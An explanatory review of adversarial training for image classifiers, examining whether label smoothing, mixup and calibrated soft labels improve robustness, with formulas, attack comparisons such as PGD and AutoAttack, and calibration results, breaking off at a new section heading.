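# Label smoothing, mixup and calibrated labels as defences in adversarial training

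## Adversarial training, soft labels and the attacks used to test them

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, nearly always an image classifier, to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input to make it fail. The developer changes each training image slightly, in whatever direction most increases the network's error, and trains the network to name the correct class anyway. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few defences that stronger attacks had not defeated. It is still a partial remedy, since a standard network trained this way gets 87% of ordinary test photographs right but about 44% once an attacker can adjust the pixels.

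Adversarial training usually pairs each image with a one-hot target, which gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Many researchers suspect that one-hot targets make networks overconfident and easy to fool, and have replaced them with soft labels, which spread probability over more than one class. These defences often scored very well, but some of the scores fell sharply when other people ran better attacks. A high score could therefore mean that soft labels leave fewer harmful alterations for an attacker to find, or only that they make the same alterations harder to find. Telling which is true requires some detail about the attacks, because attacks with the same name can differ.

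### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example for a classifier $f$ is an altered image $x'$ that stays close to an original image $x$ of true class $y$, but for which $f(x') \neq y$. Closeness is usually set by the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Most experiments on colour photographs use $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight, which a person will hardly notice. The attacker usually also has white-box access, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines as knowledge of the architecture, the weights and any other information the attack needs.

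Such small changes do harm because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that 8-bit images discard any detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that size. They then showed why even a linear classifier can fail to ignore them. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average weight size.

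### One-step and multi-step training

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image, so it is practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses cut the network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%, an early sign of the overconfidence that advocates of soft labels hope to reduce.

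The general form of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

It reads from the inside out. For the current weights, the inner maximisation looks for the allowed alteration $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that altered image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, takes several small signed gradient steps of size $\eta$, and after each step clips the result back into the allowed range (the operation $\Pi$):

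$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD-7 means seven steps of projected gradient descent, and PGD-20 means twenty. Training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, used seven steps of 2/255 each, within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The number of attack steps used in training matters most when the perturbation budget is large. A network can then learn to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces without becoming robust to anything else, and Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness to PGD. When the budget is small, the loss is often nearly linear around the image, so one step ends close to where several would, and training on FGSM examples is less of a problem. Multi-step training avoids the large-budget failure but needs more computation, since seven attack steps add seven forward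 and backward passes for every batch.

Their PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share still correct after a stated attack within the budget, was 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after PGD-7 and 45.8% after PGD-20. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and reached similar loss values each time, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, but not for a number of later defences.

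This procedure uses the label $y$ twice, in the loss that the attack raises and in the loss that training lowers. A defence can soften the label in either loss or both.

Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) measured a drop in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% at the best point in training to 48.6% at the end. It also found that stopping plain PGD training early could match nearly all the recent improvements on it. A new defence can therefore look better than it is if the baseline was trained for too long.

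Five datasets recur in the experiments on soft labels:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs in 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each.
- SVHN consists of 32 × 32 crops of house-number digits from Google Street View, in ten classes.
- Tiny ImageNet takes 200 classes from the much larger ImageNet collection and shrinks the images to 64 × 64.
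- STL-10 has ten classes at 96 × 96 pixels, with only 5,000 labelled training images.

Robust accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another. With the same method and budget, Rice and colleagues got 61.0% on SVHN, 56.8% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on CIFAR-100 at the best point in training.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing comes from ordinary image classification. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it to make a large network less confident and so less prone to overfit. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $s$, the target probability for the correct class $y$ and for any other class $k$ becomes

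$$q(y) = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}, \qquad q(k) = \frac{s}{K}$$

With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, smoothing spreads 0.1 evenly over all the classes, so the correct class gets $0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91$ and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The original experiments used the same factor on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where the correct class gets 0.9001.

This final probability on the correct class, the true-class mass, is the number to compare between papers, because authors define their smoothing parameters differently. With ten classes, a parameter of 0.9 could mean any of the following.

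| What the parameter 0.9 stands for | True-class mass | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Probability spread evenly over all ten classes | 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Probability spread evenly over the nine wrong classes | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability left on the correct class | 0.90 | 0.011 |

The middle row is a uniform label, from which a network could learn nothing about the class. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained with the label in the top row, though it looks almost as useless.

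Smoothing also changes the network's scores. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot target equals $-\log p_y$ and keeps falling however far the correct logit rises above the others. For a soft label, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label, which fixes the gap between the correct logit and each of the others. This gap is $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ when the true-class mass is 0.91, but only $\ln(0.19/0.09) \approx 0.75$ when it is 0.19. Attacks work on these logits, so a defence that shrinks the gaps between them may alter the attack as much as the classifier.

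Mixup softens the label by changing the image along with it. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random and average both the images and the one-hot labels with the same weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If mixup combines a cat image and a dog image with $\lambda = 0.7$, the network trains on 0.7 times the cat image plus 0.3 times the dog image, with the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(a,a)$ distribution. Setting $a = 1$ makes every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely, while a small $a$ mostly gives weights near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates. Mixing two cat images still gives a one-hot cat label. On clean CIFAR-10 images, mixup cut the test error of one common network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Rice and colleagues also tried it as a remedy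 for robust overfitting, but found no significant gain over early stopping.

### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. A network that makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 80 of them right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

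Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to predictions of mixed confidence. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

All 100 predictions above fall into one bin, so the ECE is $|0.80 - 0.95| = 0.15$. If we add 100 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 60 are correct, the ECE halves to 0.075, although the network is just as overconfident on the first 100.

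ECE is still the measure that scientific papers usually report, according to Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). The notes also describe a way to cheat it, which is to give every prediction a confidence equal to the classifier's overall accuracy. The ECE is then zero, but the confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE doesn't imply robustness either. A network that classifies 45% of attacked images correctly, and reports 45% confidence on all of them, is perfectly calibrated but wrong most of the time.

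### What the attacks maximise

Whoever runs PGD has to choose a quantity to raise. What the attacker wants is a wrong answer, but that is a yes-or-no outcome with no slope to follow, so every attack uses some smoother stand-in. The default is the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of logits is

$$L_{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is $(p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to zero. Computer arithmetic may then round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying all logits by 100 can cause this without changing the classifier's decisions, because the largest logit stays the largest. Croce and Hein found this problem in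 a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD became far more effective when they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change any predictions.

The margin loss does without the softmax. It is the best wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$L_{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It comes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that has no fixed budget. As Tramèr and colleagues describe it, the attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds, balancing the loss against the size of the change and using binary search to set the weight between them. Mądry and colleagues took only the loss function, ran PGD on it, and labelled the result "CW". According to Fu and colleagues, most defence papers do the same. A column headed "CW20" therefore nearly always reports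 twenty steps of PGD with the margin loss. This attack is closely related to the PGD-20 attack reported beside it, so its results are much weaker independent evidence than the name implies.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the distance between the largest logit and the third largest:

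$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.14, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the cross-entropy to about two billionths and the margin loss to −20, but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

All of these losses are untargeted, meaning that any misclassification counts as a success. The margin and DLR losses push towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may be the wrong choice because the nearest misclassified point can belong to a class that initially scores lower. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class $t$ and raises $z_t - z_y$, suitably scaled. The attacker repeats this for each wrong class and succeeds if any attempt causes a misclassification.

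The condition for a successful attack is the same under each of these losses, but the gradients PGD follows are different. On a well-behaved network, the choice of loss makes little difference. When Croce and Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, its robust accuracy was 44.75% under cross-entropy, 46.03% under the untargeted DLR loss and 44.28% under the targeted one. For a model by Kim and Wang, the figures were 56.64%, 48.41% and 35.93%. The network was the same in each test, so at least 20 points of its robust accuracy under cross-entropy came from adversarial examples that PGD missed. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) attributes some gaps of this kind to the two terms of the margin loss working against each other, and names label smoothing as a major cause.

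### AutoAttack, transfer attacks and query-only attacks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with fixed settings so that results don't depend on how well someone tunes it for each defence. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD begins with large steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, querying the model for its scores up to 5,000 times.

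Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models from published defences, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. On four CIFAR-10 models, some of the attacks worked much better than others. The last of these models, by Xiao and colleagues, uses an activation function that keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

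| Robust accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

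Readers of a robustness table should check whether "AA" in a column heading means the full AutoAttack set. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, it means only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, which had the worst single failure of any AutoAttack component in the evaluation by Croce and Hein.

In Square Attack, the attacker can query the model and see its output for an image, but can't see its weights or gradients. A transfer attack requires even less access. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and submits them to the target, relying on the fact that networks often make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network this way with PGD-7. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples from an independently trained copy and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, on examples from a network without adversarial training. When they ran the same attack directly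 on the network, its accuracy fell to 50.0%.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks, so that measured robustness exceeds true robustness. Ma and colleagues list its familiar forms as non-differentiable functions, randomness inside the model, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Xiao and colleagues designed their model to mask gradients. Slight changes to the image change which units are active and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.

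The usual way to detect masking is to compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, while FGSM takes a single step, so PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much. However, a network that Fu and colleagues trained with label smoothing and no adversarial examples had 67.2% accuracy under FGSM and 74.8% under PGD-20. An attacker with full access to the weights should also do better than one who can only send queries or use adversarial examples made for another network. In the table above, this holds for the model of Mądry and colleagues but not for that of Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% and FAB, which uses gradients, found no adversarial examples. Large changes in accuracy when the attacker changes the step size, adds random restarts or uses another loss are another warning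 sign, because the network's errors within the perturbation budget do not change.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because an adversarial example proves that an error exists, while a failed search for one proves very little. The standard checks miss, for example, the imbalance that Ma and colleagues describe. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defences, whose inventors had nearly all tested them with attacks designed for the purpose. No single attack would have sufficed for all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks fitted to a particular defence cannot be automated. An AutoAttack score is therefore a good upper estimate of a model's true robustness.

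## The argument that one-hot targets make classifiers overconfident and fragile

The case against one-hot targets has four steps:

1. Cross-entropy with a one-hot target rewards an ever larger gap between the correct logit and the others, even once the network classifies every training image correctly.
2. The growing gap makes the network more confident than its accuracy on new images justifies.
3. An overconfident network is easier to fool with small changes to the image.
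4. Soft labels limit the gap, so training on them should make the network more robust.

The growing gap follows mathematically from the loss, and experiments support its link to overconfidence, with some exceptions. The claim that overconfidence leads to fragility has much weaker support, although the case for soft labels as a defence depends on that claim.

### Why the logit gap keeps growing

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy with a target $q$, the gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is the predicted probability minus the target probability:

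$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

A one-hot target assigns the correct class a probability of exactly 1. The softmax can't produce this from finite logits, so training keeps raising the correct logit and lowering the others. With ten classes and nine equal wrong logits, the loss is about 0.095 when the correct logit is 4.5 above the others and about 0.0004 when it is 10 above.

A soft label puts an end to this. Suppose it gives the correct class a true-class mass of $m$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. If the wrong logits are equal and the correct one exceeds them by $g$, the loss is

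$$L(g) = \ln\!\big(e^{g} + K - 1\big) - m\,g$$

Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $p_y - m$. Setting this to zero and solving for the gap gives

$$g^* = \ln \frac{m}{(1-m)/(K-1)}$$

With ten classes, this preferred gap takes the following values:

| True-class mass | Mass on each other class | Preferred logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-hot) | 0 | No finite value |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.056 | 2.2 |
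| 0.25 | 0.083 | 1.1 |
| 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 (uniform) | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss rises again once the gap exceeds the value that minimizes it. With a true-class mass of 0.91, the loss is 0.50 at a gap of 4.5 and 0.90 at a gap of 10. The gap that minimizes the loss grows with the number of classes, because the same leftover mass is divided among more of them. With 100 classes and the same true-class mass, it is 6.9.

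### From a large gap to overconfidence

A network with large gaps can still be well calibrated on its training images if it is 99.9% confident and right on practically all of them. It becomes overconfident on new images, where its accuracy is lower but the large gaps remain. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tracked a VGG-16 network as it trained on CIFAR-100. Its confidence on held-out images was too low at first, but kept rising after its accuracy levelled off, and the network ended up overconfident.

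They also found that networks trained with mixup were usually better calibrated. Soft labels could explain this, but so could the mixed images, since a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has less chance to overfit. To separate the two explanations, they mixed the images as before but gave each mixture the one-hot label of whichever image had more weight, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labelled "cat". Across several datasets and networks, this version lost the calibration benefit of full mixup.

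That is good evidence that mixup needs its soft labels to improve calibration. It is less direct evidence about ordinary training, because a one-hot label on a blended image trains the network to be certain about an ambiguous picture, and ordinary photographs are rarely that ambiguous. But Thulasidasan and colleagues also found that label smoothing without mixup, which leaves the images unchanged, improved calibration in most of their comparisons.

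However, soft labels can overcorrect and make a classifier underconfident. The following errors are for ResNet-18, a common image network, and the smoothed labels assign a probability of 0.90 to the true class.

| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, $a$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $a$ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
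| Label smoothing | 0.089 | 0.066 |

Mixup with $a = 1$ mixes images more evenly, so its labels are softer on average, and it made the network underconfident. Label smoothing probably had the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the network classified 95.5% of test images correctly but was trained towards only 90% confidence. Softer labels lower confidence, so they improve calibration only if the network was overconfident.

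### A linear estimate of the smallest fooling change

Researchers often infer fragility from overconfidence without much argument. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) observe that ordinary networks are confident even when wrong, and suggest that adversarial examples exploit this. A network's confidence in its mistakes is separate from how much an input must change to cause one, though the link is a natural one to draw because attacks do produce confident mistakes.

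Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula for the size of that change. Suppose the logits are nearly linear close to an image $x$. A small alteration $\delta$ then changes each logit $z_k$ by about $\delta^{\top}\nabla_x z_k$, and the attacker wants the correct logit $z_y$ to fall below some wrong logit $z_k$. As in FGSM, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full budget, here in the direction that lowers $z_y$ relative to $z_k$. Each unit of budget then closes the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients, known as the L1 norm. The smallest budget that changes the answer is therefore about

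$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1}$$

The attacker can choose any wrong class, so the class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to L1 norm determines how robust the image is. At a budget of 8/255, the L1 norm must stay below about 144 for the image to remain correctly classified if the logit gap is 4.5, and below about 24 if the gap is 0.75.

Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing the share of images with an $\varepsilon_L$ above the budget to accuracy under real attacks. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of the full pixel range on MNIST.

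| Network | Predicted robust accuracy (%) | Under a cross-entropy attack (%) | Under a margin-loss attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 55.0 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 56.7 | 95.3 | 95.4 |

The formula agrees closely with a single-step attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but agreement is poor for the MNIST one, where the budget is so large that the logits are no longer nearly linear across it. PGD-20, which can follow curves that a linear approximation misses, reduces the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.8%. The formula is therefore best used to understand what makes a network robust, and measuring how robust it is still requires real attacks.

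According to the formula, a network can become more robust by having a larger logit gap, smaller gradients, or gradients that point in more similar directions for different logits, so that an alteration which lowers the correct logit also lowers its rivals. The larger gap is a problem for the case against one-hot targets because, if the gradients stayed the same, the large gaps that one-hot targets encourage would make a network harder to fool, and label smoothing would make it easier to fool.

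### Why lower confidence alone cannot make a network robust

The gradients do not usually stay the same. The simplest way to change a network's confidence is to multiply all its logits by a positive constant $c$, which multiplies the gradients as well:

$$\frac{c\,z_y - c\,z_k}{\lVert c\,\nabla_x z_y - c\,\nabla_x z_k \rVert_1} = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1}$$

The constant cancels, so the estimated robustness is unchanged. This holds even without the linear approximation, because rescaling never changes a decision, and so the original and rescaled networks have the same adversarial examples.

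A ten-class network with a logit gap of 4.5 and equal wrong logits is about 91% confident. Dividing all the logits by six reduces the gap to 0.75 and the confidence to about 19%. These confidences match training targets that put 0.91 and 0.19 on the true class, yet any alteration that fools one version of the network also fools the other. Rescaling can only change how many of those alterations an attack finds, as with the model by Atzmon and colleagues.

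Developers use temperature scaling to improve calibration, dividing all logits by a constant chosen on held-out images. Thulasidasan and colleagues included a temperature-scaled network when they added increasing amounts of random noise to STL-10 images. Its accuracy was identical to the original network's at every noise level, as expected, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which logit is largest. A mixup-trained network lost accuracy more slowly. At one heavy noise level it was still right about 25% of the time, when the other two were at the chance level of 10%, so mixup had changed the decisions as well as the confidence. However, the study tested only random noise, not adversarial alterations.

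Training on soft labels produces different weights from training on one-hot targets, so it could make a network more robust in a way that rescaling the logits can't. For that to happen, the difference between the logit gradients has to shrink by a larger factor than the logit gap. Lowering the label's true-class mass from 0.91 to 0.19 reduces the loss-minimising gap by a factor of six, so the gradient difference would have to become more than six times smaller. The loss doesn't require this, because the label fixes the outputs at the training images but not how steeply they change nearby. When Shafahi and colleagues tried label smoothing alone on MNIST, the gradients did shrink, but the gap shrank enough to cancel the benefit.

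### Easily attacked images are also poorly calibrated

Some evidence connects calibration with robustness. Qin, Wang and colleagues looked for the connection image by image in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), using networks without adversarial training. The networks had clean accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet. For each test image, they used the original Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest alteration, by Euclidean length, that changed the network's prediction. They then ranked the images by this distance, divided them into ten equal groups, and computed accuracy, confidence and ECE for each.

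Accuracy and confidence were both lowest for the most easily attacked images. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally largest for the easily attacked images, and ECE was close to zero for the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, since predictions for its most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

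This correlation could exist even if overconfidence does not cause fragility, because both depend on how close an image lies to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. A small change can move a nearby image across the boundary, and the network is more likely to have misclassified such an image already. A well-calibrated network would have low confidence in these cases, but an ordinary network is often overconfident. Dividing the logits by a constant could remove much of this excess confidence without changing any image's distance from the boundary or its group.

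Qin and colleagues use the correlation to improve calibration. Their method, Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), gives softer labels to images that are easier to attack, as long as the network is overconfident about them:

1. Attack the training images and sort them into ten equal groups by the size of the alteration needed. Do the same with a separate set of validation images.
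2. Start training with one-hot targets in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure the average confidence and the accuracy of each validation group $r$. Adjust the true-class mass $m_r$ of the matching training group by $m_r \leftarrow m_r - \alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r)$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant.
4. Keep $m_r$ above $1/K$ and no higher than 1, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes.

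With $\alpha = 0.005$, a group with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy loses 0.0005 of its true-class mass per pass. If the 10-point gap lasted for 200 passes, the mass would fall from 1 to 0.9. Groups whose confidence matches their accuracy keep their labels.

The method achieved a lower ECE than uniform smoothing, while clean accuracy hardly changed:

| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
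|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| One-hot targets, then temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Mixup | 0.008 | 0.017 |

AR-AdaLS had a larger advantage over uniform smoothing on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or weather effects, where average ECE was 0.167 with one-hot targets, 0.101 with uniform smoothing and 0.064 with AR-AdaLS.

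These results all concern calibration. AR-AdaLS trains on clean images, and the experiments do not test whether the resulting network is harder to attack. They do show that good calibration needs little smoothing. The best uniform labels Qin and colleagues found had a true-class mass of about 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for CIFAR-100. A mass of 0.19, like the one Fu and colleagues used, would make an accurate network severely underconfident on clean images, so training with such a label needs a justification other than calibration on those images.

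### Adversarially trained networks are less confident

Grabinski and colleagues paired 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with models of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. They measured the models' confidence on clean images and on images attacked with PGD or Square Attack. Most of the models were for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and a handful were for ImageNet.

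The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident, in the sense that their average confidence in wrong answers was lower. The difference was greatest on images altered by PGD, where the ordinary models tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. A network can do well on this measure just by being less confident about everything, and Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models are not better calibrated in general.

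The confidence scores of the robust models were also not always more informative. One measure of this is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For an ordinary WRN-28-10 model, the area was 0.93 on clean images and 0.28 under PGD. For an adversarially trained model of the same type, it was slightly lower on clean images, at 0.88, but much higher under PGD, at 0.96.

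The published calibration errors are harder to use. Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones. Most of the ordinary models are right about 95% of the time, so their ECE, as usually defined, would be only about 0.05 even if they were 100% confident in every prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated the comparison on a similar set of models and got more believable averages of 0.27 and 0.09, which again favour adversarial training. However, it found that adversarial training made calibration worse across a broader and more varied set of models.

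Underconfidence may be part of the reason. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that adversarial training corrects confident mistakes but neglects correct answers given with too little confidence. To find such answers, they reverse the usual attack and look for a small change to the input that keeps the prediction correct while lowering its confidence as far as possible. The change lowers the sum of the cross-entropy for the correct label and $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy for a uniform label. With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, this sum is smallest when the correct class has a probability of 0.25, the same output that label smoothing with a true-class mass of 0.25 favours.

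The reversed attack brought the average confidence of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training 69 percentage points below its accuracy. Standard adversarial training gave some protection, but two variants that deliberately lower confidence on altered images were more vulnerable. One of them was also underconfident under ordinary PGD. The evidence is weak because the paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, but it is consistent with the underconfidence that Thulasidasan and colleagues saw with strong mixup.

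Low confidence has not protected language models either. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reworded questions put to language models that state their confidence as a percentage. The attacks generally lowered confidence more when the prompting method had produced less confident answers before the attack. Stated percentages are not softmax probabilities, so the comparison with image classifiers is loose.

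### Which causes which

If adversarially trained networks are both more robust and less confident, the low confidence could cause the robustness or be a by-product of the training. Shafahi and colleagues give a good reason to think it is a by-product. Adversarial examples are harder to classify than clean images, so a network gets more of them wrong during training, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose a ten-class network can classify only half of its adversarial examples correctly and cannot distinguish those from the rest. Its average loss is then lowest at 50% confidence, which corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2, even though every target is one-hot. Adversarial training therefore limits the gap without soft labels, unless the network has the capacity to memorise the hard examples.

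Shafahi and colleagues' measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit this account. Adversarial training made the logit gap smaller, and training against stronger attacks shrank the logits further. According to the linear estimate, a smaller gap alone should make the networks easier to fool, but they became more robust because the gradients shrank by much more than the gap did. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the two changes were linked, and asked whether forcing the gap to be small would also shrink the gradients. If it did, label smoothing could imitate adversarial training with a fraction of the computation.

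Two pairs of CIFAR-10 models in Grabinski and colleagues' collection show that unusually low confidence does not by itself make a model robust. One architecture rescales its internal features and final weights to a fixed length, and the other averages three pretrained networks. Both had much lower confidence than the rest of the collection, with or without adversarial training. Their robust accuracies were 53.7% and 51.6% with adversarial training and 0% without it. However, their low confidence came from the architecture, and training on soft labels could affect the gradients differently.

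## Label smoothing without adversarial examples

Adversarial training is slow because the developer has to attack every training image repeatedly. Label smoothing adds almost no computation, so several researchers tried to get the same robustness from soft labels alone. Their networks did well against the standard attacks of the time, but stronger attacks reduced most of them to a few percent accuracy.

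### Defensive distillation and its cheap substitute

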